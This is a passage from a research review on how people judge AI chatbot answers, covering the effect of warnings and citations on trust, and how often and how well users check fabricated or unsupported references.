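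Blanchard and colleagues review two later studies with less encouraging results. Kıyak and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, with or without the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The notice made no significant difference to whether students took ChatGPT's advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) tried to discredit AI as a source before people read misinformation it had generated. Participants came to trust AI less in general, but the false claims still influenced their reasoning about as much as before.

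The results may differ because Nahar's participants only had to judge the answers, whereas Kıyak's had to make a diagnosis. Someone rating accuracy can express a slight doubt by choosing 3 instead of 4, but the same doubt may not be enough to change whether they take the advice when they have a decision to make. If so, the results don't really conflict, because the same warning could lower everyone's ratings a little without changing their decisions.

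People who need an answer may also prefer a doubtful one to none. In the 2026 experiment, some participants saw a chatbot that occasionally declined to answer. They rated hallucinations as less accurate than genuine answers, but were more satisfied with a hallucination than with a refusal, by roughly a point and a half on a five-point scale. Nahar and colleagues also cite a study in which an AI-generated persona made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no information about. Users accepted the invented answer in more than half of those cases.

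The size of an error may have opposite effects when people rate answers and when they use them to make a decision. When Nahar's participants rated answers, they believed major hallucinations less than minor ones. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two experiments, with 295 and 242 participants, in which people chose a medication after reading standard information and a chatbot's reply. In the first experiment, stronger hallucinations shifted people's understanding of a risk.

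Asking people to evaluate an answer doesn't necessarily stop them from going along with a false one. In the quiz by Pak and colleagues, students rated the quality of each chatbot answer and their trust in the chatbot immediately before choosing their own answer, but they still went along with most of the hallucinations. They may have had doubts but no better answer to give, since the questions were hard and a wrong guess carried no extra penalty.

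Blanchard and colleagues emphasise the difference between general and specific warnings. A general warning applies equally to every sentence a chatbot writes, so it does not help the reader decide what to check. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues (2023), people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail became better at detecting its errors in three kinds of task.

A warning can also be specific to one answer. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park had a chatbot begin some answers with "I'm not sure". Participants opened the cited source for 70% of those answers and 30% of the others. Among answers with irrelevant citations, though, the share that people adopted fell only from 60% to 50%. The study had six participants, so it is only weak evidence that doubts about a particular answer can prompt people to check it.

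Specific warnings may well work better, but this can't explain why Nahar's group and Kıyak's group got different results, because both used general warnings. The difference between rating answers and using them to make decisions is a more likely explanation. Medical students may also have seen the ChatGPT notice so often that they no longer read it, in which case the trial compared two groups who were equally used to ignoring it. To settle this, a study would have to give the same warning to people who rate answers and to people who use them.

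It is also unclear whether warnings improve sensitivity at all. Bo and colleagues (2025) gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic and estimation problems. They tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left users to work out the answer themselves. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each measure made people less likely to follow bad advice in at least some conditions, but generally did not help them tell good advice from bad. In signal detection terms, the measures mostly shifted people's threshold for accepting advice. Some participants also became more confident after making a poor choice.

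A warning that chatbots invent references would be more specific than the usual notice and would give readers a clear instruction to look up every reference. None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared different kinds of content, so we don't know whether such a warning would lead people to examine references more closely than the rest of an answer.

### Teaching students to judge references

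The closest thing to a test with actual references is a classroom exercise described in *Retracting ChatGPT* (Franzoni Velázquez, Huerta and Jensen, 2024). The researchers first examined references from three versions of ChatGPT and found that most were hallucinated or only partly complete. They then designed a lesson around a video and a worksheet, in which 66 students evaluated the completeness of a sample of the same references. Most students correctly answered questions about the video, but only some evaluated the references correctly.

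The lesson probably trained students to verify references more than to recognise fabricated ones by reading. Students can see whether a field is empty, but that doesn't show whether the work exists, because a fabricated reference can be complete and a genuine one can lack page numbers. They have to look the work up to find out whether the details are right. The exercise therefore doesn't measure how many fabricated references students could have picked out by eye. It does suggest that students can understand a lesson about the problem and still misjudge the references in front of them.

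The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* describes a chemistry course that explicitly taught students to look up the references a chatbot had supplied and check whether they were real. The work made some students curious about how to compare sources. Of the references they confirmed as real, only 58% were relevant to the essay topic. Practice at spotting invented references would not have exposed the irrelevant ones, because those papers existed.

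### What prior knowledge adds

The simplest way to notice a false claim is to know the truth already, and the quiz results fit this explanation quite well. Students without a chatbot answered 39% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answers to about 19% of the questions. Students with the neutral chatbot rejected about 17% of its hallucinations, close to the share expected if they caught only the errors they already knew to be wrong. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that these students had little separate ability to sense falsehood. Students with the polite chatbot rejected 33%, so prior knowledge can't fully explain their results.

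People do much better when the relevant facts are fresh in their minds. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), Zhu, Zhong and colleagues showed 27 volunteers a picture for six seconds and then a description of it, one word at a time. A model had written the descriptions, and half of the 120 sentences contained an error. The volunteers judged 84% of the sentences correctly and recognised between 86% and 91% of the errors, depending on the type. Together, these figures imply a hit rate of about 88% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%. The corresponding d' is about 2, roughly five times the estimate for students with Pak's neutral chatbot.

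The comparison is loose, since the volunteers knew they were looking for mismatches and had just seen the evidence. Still, it suggests that people do poorly elsewhere more because they lack information than because they cannot notice errors in fluent text.

Zhu and colleagues also recorded the volunteers' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a volunteer caught an error, the brain responded more strongly to the false word than to a true word within about the first 100 to 200 milliseconds. When a volunteer missed an error, this early increase was absent. It seems that people who missed an error had usually never paid it special attention, rather than noticing it and then dismissing their doubt. But each volunteer missed only about seven false sentences on average, so this part of the analysis rests on few examples.

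Motivation does little to make up for a lack of knowledge. In the 2025 experiment, people who enjoy analytical thinking rated major hallucinations lower than other participants did, but they were no better with minor ones. Yet they were more confident in all their ratings. In the 2026 experiment, people with a strong desire for definite answers were worse at separating true from false. Their ratings of genuine answers and hallucinations differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people more comfortable with uncertainty.

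Knowing a research field probably helps people recognise genuine references more than it helps them spot fabricated ones. Chatbots tend to cite famous papers. Rao and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which models suggested references for passages from machine learning papers. The suggested papers that existed had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the works the passages actually cited. In the Michigan chemistry course, the correct references also tended to have more citations and to come from higher-impact journals than the fabricated or incomplete ones. An expert would therefore recognise many of the genuine references and would seldom flag them by mistake.

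Fabricated citations are harder to catch. An expert who doesn't recognise a title may have missed the paper. Outside their field, readers can infer almost nothing from not recognising a title, which is why *HalluCitation Matters* rates manual detection there as nearly infeasible. Expertise is probably most useful for deciding which citations to look up. In a list of well-known papers, an expert can start with the one they have never heard of, though nobody has measured how often such a paper turns out to be fabricated.

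## How the mere presence of citations changes trust

The experiments on reading mostly used answers without sources, but chatbots now usually include them. Readers who never open a link still see it, and its presence may make the answer more convincing whether or not the source supports it.

### Relevant and random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this with live question answering. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and invited each to ask ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Each group saw answers with no citations, one or five. The citations were numerals that showed a web address when participants moved the mouse over them. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it on a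 slider from 1 to 10.

Some participants got relevant links and others got random ones. To find relevant links, the software searched Google for the finished answer and took the top results. The random links came from searches for earlier participants' questions. GPT-4 had not used either kind of link to write the answer, and the "relevant" pages did not necessarily support it. The random links led to real pages about something else, so they were unsupported citations rather than fabricated references.

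| Citations shown | Answers rated | Mean trust (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 (2.46) |
| One | 959 | 8.10 (2.26) |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 (2.22) |

Citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, or 0.17 standard deviations. This is a small effect, though people already trusted the answers without citations so much that trust had little room to rise. Trust did not differ significantly between answers with one citation and answers with five.

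Ding and colleagues have weaker evidence on random citations than their abstract suggests. They write that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". In a regression that controlled for age, education, politics and other traits, citations added 0.39 points to trust, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no citations, and Ding and colleagues did not test this difference across all the answers. The estimate is also doubtful, because the same coefficients imply that cited answers gained about 0.28 points overall, while the raw averages for cited and uncited answers differ by 0.41, and the demographic controls are unlikely to explain the gap.

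The analysis also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten. If ratings by the same person correlate at 0.3, for example, the true standard errors are nearly twice the published ones. The overall effect of citations would still be significant after this correction, but the penalty for random citations would not.

Another reason to doubt that penalty is that participants could identify a random citation only by hovering over it, and they hovered over citations in only about a tenth of the cited answers. When they hovered over random citations, they gave the answer an average rating of 7.55, about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. A drop of that size in a tenth of the answers would lower the overall average by about 0.06 points, far less than the 0.27-point penalty. Discovering a random citation might also have lowered participants'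 trust in later answers, but Ding and colleagues checked for this and found no such drop. So the penalty may largely reflect chance differences between the 87 people who got random links and the 110 who got relevant ones. If so, random citations raised trust about as much as relevant ones did, and the abstract may be right.

### Why checking went with lower trust

Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but the experiment can't show that checking reduced their trust. Participants chose whether to check, and those who did may already have doubted the answer. Whether participants saw citations, however, was random, so the groups with and without citations should otherwise have been alike on average.

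Ding and colleagues expected low trust to lead people to check. They borrow the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, as when a customer leaves a mechanic alone to repair a car. A weak answer could also have caused both the low rating and the check. To find out whether checking itself lowers trust, researchers would have to choose at random which participants check.

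"Checking" here also meant only moving the mouse over the citation number, which revealed an address. Participants could do this by accident or without reading any of the source.

### A larger experiment with partly bad references

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment and registered their analysis plan in advance. They showed 4,927 US adults Google AI search answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Of these participants, 785 saw the answers with clickable references and 814 saw the same text without them. Participants rated whether each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and the researchers combined these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

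References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12, also on a seven-point scale. Both effects were statistically significant but very small. The effect on trust was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, about half the effect Ding and colleagues found.

Li and Aral also replaced one link in each of seven answers. The new link was dead in five of them and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each person in the reference group saw three of the altered answers. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for these. The difference was not significant, and the largest loss within the 95% confidence interval was about 0.05 points.

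Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". But each answer had only one bad link, so the experiment supports a narrower claim, that one bad reference among good ones hardly reduces trust. It didn't test answers in which every reference was bad. The result for irrelevant links is also very imprecise because it rests on two answers. The interval runs from a loss of about 0.14 points to a gain of about 0.12, so an irrelevant link could have cancelled the whole benefit of having references.

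One of the original answers contained a more serious error by accident. When asked how governments fight inflation, Google's system included more public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Even so, inflation was one of only three topics on which references significantly increased trust.

### How well citations supported AI search answers

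In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) examined the citations of four systems that used web searches to answer questions in early 2023. They gave each system 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. They paid 34 annotators to judge the answers after the annotators had taken a qualification test and received personal feedback.

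The annotators first rated each answer's fluency and usefulness on five-point scales. They then judged whether the cited pages fully supported each statement, and whether each citation gave its statement full, partial or no support. In one example, an answer stated that the James Webb telescope had taken the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, but the cited NASA page reported only that the telescope had confirmed that such a planet existed.

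The researchers computed two measures from these judgments. *Citation recall* is the share of statements fully supported by their citations, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that support their statement. A citation that partly supported its statement counted towards precision only if the statement's citations together fully supported the statement and no single one did.

| System | Perceived usefulness (1–5) | Citation recall | Citation precision |
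|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% |

Only about half of the statements had full support, yet annotators found the answers very useful. Systems with less precise citations tended to give answers that seemed more useful, with a correlation of −0.96 between precision and usefulness. But this correlation rests on four averages that differ by less than 0.3 points in usefulness. Annotators also rated usefulness before they judged the sources, so the correlation doesn't show that people like bad citations.

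Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. Bing Chat followed the wording of its sources most closely, so they usually supported what it wrote, but the copied text did not always answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it reproduced statements about biological evolution, which were accurately cited but not much use as an answer.

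Annotators rated YouChat's answers the most useful, even though it often cited nothing for its statements. Usefulness isn't the same as trust, but this suggests that fluent and relevant text can impress people without citations.

These systems are now mainly of historical interest, but later audits found similar problems. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) summarises a 2025 audit of several models with web access, in which 50% to 90% of statements were not fully supported by the cited sources. Even for a top system, about 30% of individual claims were unsupported. In another 2025 test, by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, AI search engines cited the wrong news source 60% of the time. The audits used different tasks and definitions, so they don't show whether citations improved after 2023.

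A cited source can even contradict the claim it is meant to support. Aral and colleagues describe an answer in which Google's AI said that women who had an abortion faced higher risks of infection and haemorrhage. The cited study had found those higher risks in women who decided against an abortion.

### Do users prefer answers with more citations?

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied people who were asking their own questions. Visitors to a public website typed in a question, received answers from two anonymous models with web search, and could vote for the answer they preferred. Between March and May 2025, the site collected about 12,000 votes on 13 models.

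The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. With a term for citations, it looks like this:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (citations in A − citations in B)

Here β measures how strongly votes go with the difference in citations, expressed on a standard scale. The researchers estimated β at 0.209, so if two models are equally strong, an answer one unit ahead on this scale will win about 55% of the votes.

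Miroyan and colleagues tested whether users cared if a cited page supported the claim. They downloaded the pages cited in 780 conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and labelled each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it, and human experts checked some of the labels. Users seemed to favour supporting and irrelevant citations about equally, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

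Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational", and length may explain much of the result. Users preferred longer answers (coefficient 0.334). A longer answer usually makes more claims, so it tends to have more supporting citations and more irrelevant ones. Both would then correlate with votes even if users ignored the citations. The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations don't appear to control for length.

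Labelling errors would also make the two kinds look more alike than they are. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were on a related subject, and some claims differed only subtly from what the page said. A user would have had to read such pages closely to notice anything wrong.

The Search Arena votes seem to conflict with Ding and colleagues' finding that five citations were no better than one. But Search Arena users could compare a well-referenced answer side by side with one that had fewer references, which Ding and colleagues' participants could not do. Length may also account for the difference, since Ding and colleagues kept all their answers short. The experiments deserve more weight than the votes, and their only consistent finding is that having references raises trust a little.

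### Is it reasonable to trust a cited answer more?

People who trust an answer more because it has citations may be making a sensible inference, since opening every source takes time and writers who give sources are often more careful than those who don't. When an experimenter attaches random links without telling participants, the presence of citations no longer indicates a more reliable answer. Participants who still rely on it are wrong in the experiment, but the same habit might serve them well elsewhere.

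Readers also seem to rely on citations selectively. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) compared several kinds of explanation and found that naming sources increased trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. Participants largely ignored sources for subjective questions, which a source is less able to settle. Their trust also did not always match the quality of the answer.

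Whether the inference works depends on how often right and wrong answers come with citations. By Bayes' rule:

odds that a cited answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers with citations / share of wrong answers with citations)

Suppose that 70% of all answers are right. The table uses invented citation rates to show what a reader could then infer.

| Right answers with citations | Wrong answers with citations | Chance that a cited answer is right | Chance that an uncited answer is right |
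|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 82% | 30% |
| 95% | 90% | 71% | 54% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% | no such answers |

If right answers have citations twice as often as wrong ones, readers should trust cited answers more. Citations are no guide to accuracy if every answer has them. If nearly every answer does, a citation is little reason for trust, but a missing one is still a warning. The experiments measured only the difference in trust between cited and uncited answers, so we can't tell whether citations raised trust or their absence lowered it.

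Readers are probably right to infer that an answer with citations is more likely to be accurate when they compare a model that has web search with one that doesn't. Miroyan and colleagues found that search raised the accuracy of Gemini models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to about 90%. Models with search usually cite what they find, so citations are some evidence that the model looked something up, though a model without search can invent references.

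When two systems both search and cite, the number of citations is mostly a poor guide to which is more likely to be right, because their accuracy differs so little, at least on simple factual questions. The ten search models that Miroyan and colleagues tested on SimpleQA all scored between 89% and 93%, although their win rates in user votes ranged from 29% to 67%.

Citations are now so common that their presence can carry little information about whether an answer is right. Aral and colleagues report that 92% of Google's AI answers to queries unrelated to Covid showed references in 2025. If 70% of all these answers were right, and every answer without references was wrong, an answer with references would still have only a 76% chance of being right. For Covid queries, only half of the answers had references, so their presence could in principle be more informative there.

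Citations may also become a weaker sign of reliability over time. A careful human author has to find a source before citing it, but a model can add a citation with almost no effort. If developers train models on votes like those in Search Arena, they may reward the number of citations rather than their accuracy. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), which examined 1,517 references in nine systems, concludes that current designs often reduce references to "static decorations".

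The contents of a source are more informative than its presence, provided that readers look at them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues, who found that sources made people more confident in answers, but that people who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on an answer. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations let participants see the analysis behind each claim about a dataset. Participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, when they had these citations.

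Citations may be a poor sign that the source supports an answer, even where they are a good sign that the answer is right. A system can answer nine out of ten simple questions correctly and still cite irrelevant pages for many of its claims. This may matter little to someone who only wants the answer, but a student or lawyer who copies the citation also relies on the source supporting the claim, which a correct answer does not guarantee.

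## How often people check sources, and how well they do it

Estimates of how often people look at sources differ greatly depending on whether researchers log clicks and mouse movements or ask people about their habits.

### What the logs record

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates ask nine chatbots questions and judge whether the answers were accurate. They gave the students no instructions about references. On every system, the students hovered over references and clicked on them less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students were still satisfied, rating most of the systems above 4 out of 5.

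Twelve students are too few to establish a rate for people in general, or even to rank nine chatbots. It is also unclear whether the percentages are shares of answers or of references. The students rarely opened anything if 12% is a share of answers, but they were fairly diligent if it is a share of references, because ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average and they would have opened about one of them.

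Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger log of everyday Google searches in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The log came from 900 US adults who agreed to have their browsing recorded throughout March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, a machine-written summary at the top of the results page. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of the visits, compared with 15% on pages without a summary.

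The 1% figure probably understates how often people check sources. Chapekis and colleagues counted a check only if the next page a person opened was one of the summary's first three sources, so they missed anyone who checked a claim by running a second search. They also collected the summaries in April, up to six weeks after the searches, and Google may have cited other pages by then. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would still be low. Nobody had asked these people to judge accuracy, and many of their searches probably weren't worth checking.

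People opened few sources in one experiment, even though its writing task gave them more reason to do so. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 people write a short essay on a disputed policy question, such as whether the US should provide universal health care. Participants used a chatbot with web search and were told to use credible and accurate information. Most saw the chatbot's sources in one of four layouts, and the rest saw none. Those who saw sources clicked on them an average of 0.32 to 0.85 times, depending on the layout, in a conversation of at least four turns.

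As people gain experience with a research tool, they may open sources more or less often, depending on what the tool already shows them. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues analysed more than 250,000 queries to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). One of Asta's tools writes a report in which each citation opens a card with supporting excerpts from the paper. Users clicked on this evidence 27% more often, in relative terms, by their fourth query than on their first. In Asta's other tool, which lists papers with a short summary of each, clicks through to the papers fell by 24% over the same period. Haddad and colleagues think the summaries gave experienced users enough context.

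None of these logs records whether a person verified a claim. Someone may open a page out of interest in the topic and never compare it with the claim. Equally, someone who checks the claim with a colleague or in a textbook leaves no click.

### What people say they do

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people online, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do.

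The claim that more than a third of users check everything is hard to believe, because logs record so few clicks. Some participants said both that they always verified answers and that they accepted the model's summaries uncritically. The questionnaire included an example of a hallucination, which reduced some participants' trust and may have made others want to appear careful. "Verify" can also mean different things, and several participants described judging answers by intuition or common sense.

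*When Should I Trust This?* reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Only 14 said they always verified answers, 39 said they never did, and the other 947 fell in between. Much of the difference from Ryser and colleagues' 38% may come from the wording. The US survey asked separately about seven ways of checking, including looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and asking an expert. If only people who always did all seven counted as "always" verifying, that would help explain why there were so few.

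Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on model outputs without checking their accuracy. The reported share of people who don't check therefore ranges from 4% to 66%, which is too wide for any of these figures to be much use as an estimate of behaviour. Neither Ryser and colleagues nor the US survey compared people's answers with logs of what they did.

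Self-reports are more useful for showing when people decide to check. A quarter of Ryser and colleagues' participants said that whether they checked depended on the consequences of an error, and some checked answers for university or work but not for everyday questions. In the US survey, 52.2% said they checked to make sure information was accurate before sharing it, and 38.9% said they checked because the subject was important.

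Some people check sources only when something seems wrong, and a fluent fabricated reference rarely seems wrong. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' study wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me".

### Does checking prevent mistakes?

The most detailed evidence comes from two studies by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In the first, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. They then tried the same questions again, using follow-up prompts such as a request for sources. They could open any source ChatGPT gave but could not search the web themselves.

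ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants accepted it in nine of those. They were slightly more confident in these wrong answers than in the correct ones they accepted (6.15 against 5.97 on a seven-point scale).

Over both attempts, ChatGPT provided sources in 47 cases, and participants checked them in 30. In four of those 30, they still agreed with a wrong answer from ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues report seven cases in which participants checked sources and answered correctly although ChatGPT was wrong. By that count, ChatGPT was wrong in 11 of the checked cases, and participants agreed with it in four of them, or more than a third. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that 4 in 30 (13%) understates how often checking fails, because ChatGPT apparently gave no wrong answer in most of the 30 cases.

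One success involved a puzzle about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT got the board's size wrong. The participant at first accepted its answer, but noticed the error after looking at the sources. This was a very easy check because the participant needed only one fact from them.

The second study was a controlled experiment with 308 US adults, which Kim and colleagues registered in advance. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer. For each question, participants saw a prepared response from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Half of the responses came with an explanation, and half with links to three sources.

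The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column gives the sensitivity measure d', calculated here from the average rates. It is positive if participants accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
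| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

When answers came without an explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with correct ones by about 6. Kim and colleagues do not include the 6-point rise among the significant effects they report, but they do include the difference between the two effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

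Sources helped, but people still did only slightly better than chance with them. Without sources, people accepted more wrong answers than correct ones, because the researchers had picked questions where the wrong answer seemed more plausible.

Few people opened the sources, which makes the small benefit less surprising. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, while 45 did so every time they could. Participants clicked in 25.8% of the cases with sources, compared with 63.8% in the think-aloud study. In the think-aloud study, a researcher was listening and many participants had just asked ChatGPT for the sources, so the lower figure is probably closer to normal behaviour.

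When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, and those who didn't click 24.2%. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. These rates imply a d' of about 0.6 with clicking and almost exactly 0 without. As in Ding and colleagues' experiment, people chose when to check and gave lower ratings when they did, so clicking may not have caused the whole difference.

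Even people who clicked accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The sources were all real, relevant and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues had picked three at random from a longer list, so the page a participant opened may not have settled the question. Some participants may also have glanced at a page without finding the relevant figure. Participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on questions where they clicked and 1.08 minutes on the others, which leaves about a minute for reading up to three web pages.

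The experiment therefore measures the effect of checking when the sources are good. If the links had been fabricated, a click might have exposed this immediately, but the large majority who didn't click would have had no such warning.

### The steps of a check

Checking a scholarly citation takes more work than checking the short factual answers to Theta's questions, and each step exposes a different kind of error. The table uses the false citations from the sample answer about fabricated sources, in which a chatbot invented a paper by Marchetti and Oduya, garbled the citation of one by Pak and misrepresented one by Loth.

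| Step | What it exposes | What survives | Why a genuine citation may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the title | Most fabricated references, such as Marchetti and Oduya | Corrupted references with a real title, and unsupported citations | The database lacks the work, or the title contains a typo |
| Compare the title, authors, year and identifier with the record | Corrupted references, such as the one to Pak, and identifiers that belong to another paper | Unsupported citations | A preprint and its journal version have different details |
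| Open the text | Works that are plainly about something else | Works on the right subject that do not contain the claim | The work is out of print or behind a paywall |
| Compare the claim with the text | Unsupported citations, such as the one to Loth | Claims that the source makes but gets wrong | The source makes the claim in other words, or in an appendix |

It is tempting to stop after the first step, because finding the title feels like success. The last step usually takes the most work. The University of Sydney's *When a real reference isn't real evidence* is a lecturer's account of marking a tissue engineering assignment. Students had to justify values in a simulation, such as how fast oxygen diffuses, with references and supporting quotes. Most did this properly, but a few cited papers that did not appear to exist, and others attributed quotes to real papers that did not contain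 them.

The lecturer could often tell fairly quickly that a cited paper did not exist. To identify a false quote, the lecturer had to open the paper, search for the wording and check whether the same claim appeared elsewhere in the text. If the paper was a scanned image, searching might not work, and the lecturer then had to read sections by eye.

This assignment had fewer than 20 references, whereas a thesis may have more than 100. The lecturer suggests that markers check a sample, which is sensible but will miss many false references. If 3 of 100 references are false, a random sample of 10 has only a 27% chance of including one, and a sample of 20 has a 49% chance. Markers can do better by choosing the references that matter most to the argument or that they have never heard of.

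### A class that had to check everything

The chemistry students at Michigan had better conditions for checking references than most people. Their course taught them to look up a chatbot's references, their instructors required them to verify every one, and they had access to specialist databases.

According to the University of Michigan Library's summary of Sevryugina and Vargas (2026), 47% of the 456 references contained at least one fabricated element. This was usually the year, issue or volume, but in the average essay about a quarter of the titles were also wrong. Despite the instructions, 49% of the final student reports still contained fabricated references.

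Still, the students probably removed many errors. If 47% of references were faulty and the faults were spread evenly, a draft with only five references would have contained at least one faulty one 96% of the time, so 49% is a large improvement. The comparison is rough because faults tend to cluster in particular essays, and it is unclear from the summary whether a real paper with a wrong issue number counts as a "fabricated reference" in the 49%.

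It is also unclear why the remaining errors survived. The library suggests time pressure, overconfidence or disengagement. Students may have skipped some references, stopped checking once they found a matching title, or left in a reference they knew was false because they had nothing to replace it with. The final essays don't show which of these happened. But a lack of warning can't explain the errors, since the whole assignment was about false references.

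Many students reported spending more than an hour in total checking references and combining the chatbot's text with their own writing, so the figure doesn't give a time per reference. The effort made some students less interested in using chatbots for later assignments.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no trace of a work suggests, but doesn't prove, that the work is fabricated. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) faced this problem in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, for which they collected 17,443 references that four models had written without web search. The study is aimed at software engineers, but its 144 questions range from computer science to medicine and the humanities.

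A program looked up each reference in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, two large databases of publications, and scored the best match:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t, a, y and v measure how well the title, authors, year and venue agree with the record, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The program labelled a reference "existing" if it scored at least 0.85 and "fabricated" if it scored below 0.60 or had no match. It labelled references with scores in between "unresolved".

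In the middle category, the score alone can't separate a corrupted reference from a genuine one. A reference with the right title, year and venue but invented authors scores 0.80. A correct reference to a preprint also scores 0.80 if the database lists only the journal version from two years later, because the title and authors match but the year and venue don't.

Between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved, depending on the model and the prompt. This is not a fabrication rate, nor does it show that people could not have resolved these cases. To test how accurate the labels were, Zhao and colleagues checked 100 references by hand, using Google Scholar and the computer science bibliography DBLP.

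| Program's label | Real | Fabricated | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing (32) | 31 | 0 | 1 |
| Unresolved (35) | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| Fabricated (33) | 2 | 29 | 2 |

Most of the unresolved references that could be settled were fabricated. But two references that the program had called fabricated were real, and 18 of the 100 remained undecided even after a manual search. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases in the sample, so a smaller share would remain undecided in an ordinary reference list. But they were checking references for a study of fabrication, and a student or editor would probably give up sooner.

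How much a failed search reveals depends on how common fabrications are and how often the search misses real works. If b is the share of references that are fabricated, m is the share of genuine works that the search misses, and the search never finds a fabricated work, then

chance that a missing work is fabricated = b / (b + (1 − b) × m)

Suppose that a search misses 5% of genuine works. If a chatbot fabricates 20% of the references in a list, a work that the search can't find has an 83% chance of being fabricated. If only 1% of the list is fabricated, the chance is 17%. A failed search should therefore worry a reader much more if the list came from a chatbot without search than if it came from a careful author.

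Searching a second database has limited benefit because databases tend to have the same gaps. An old book, a local report or a thesis in a less widely read language may be missing from all of them. Looking where the work should appear is often more informative. If the contents page of the cited journal volume lists a different article on the cited pages, the reference is wrong, though it might be a garbled reference to a real article published elsewhere.

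People who search for a missing work also don't know when to stop searching. The benchmark *CiteME* (2024) illustrates the difference this makes. It presents a passage from a scientific paper with the citation removed, and the task is to find the cited paper. Experts selected passages that referred to a single paper and gave enough context to find it. *CiteME* tested people as well as language models, to make sure that the task was possible.

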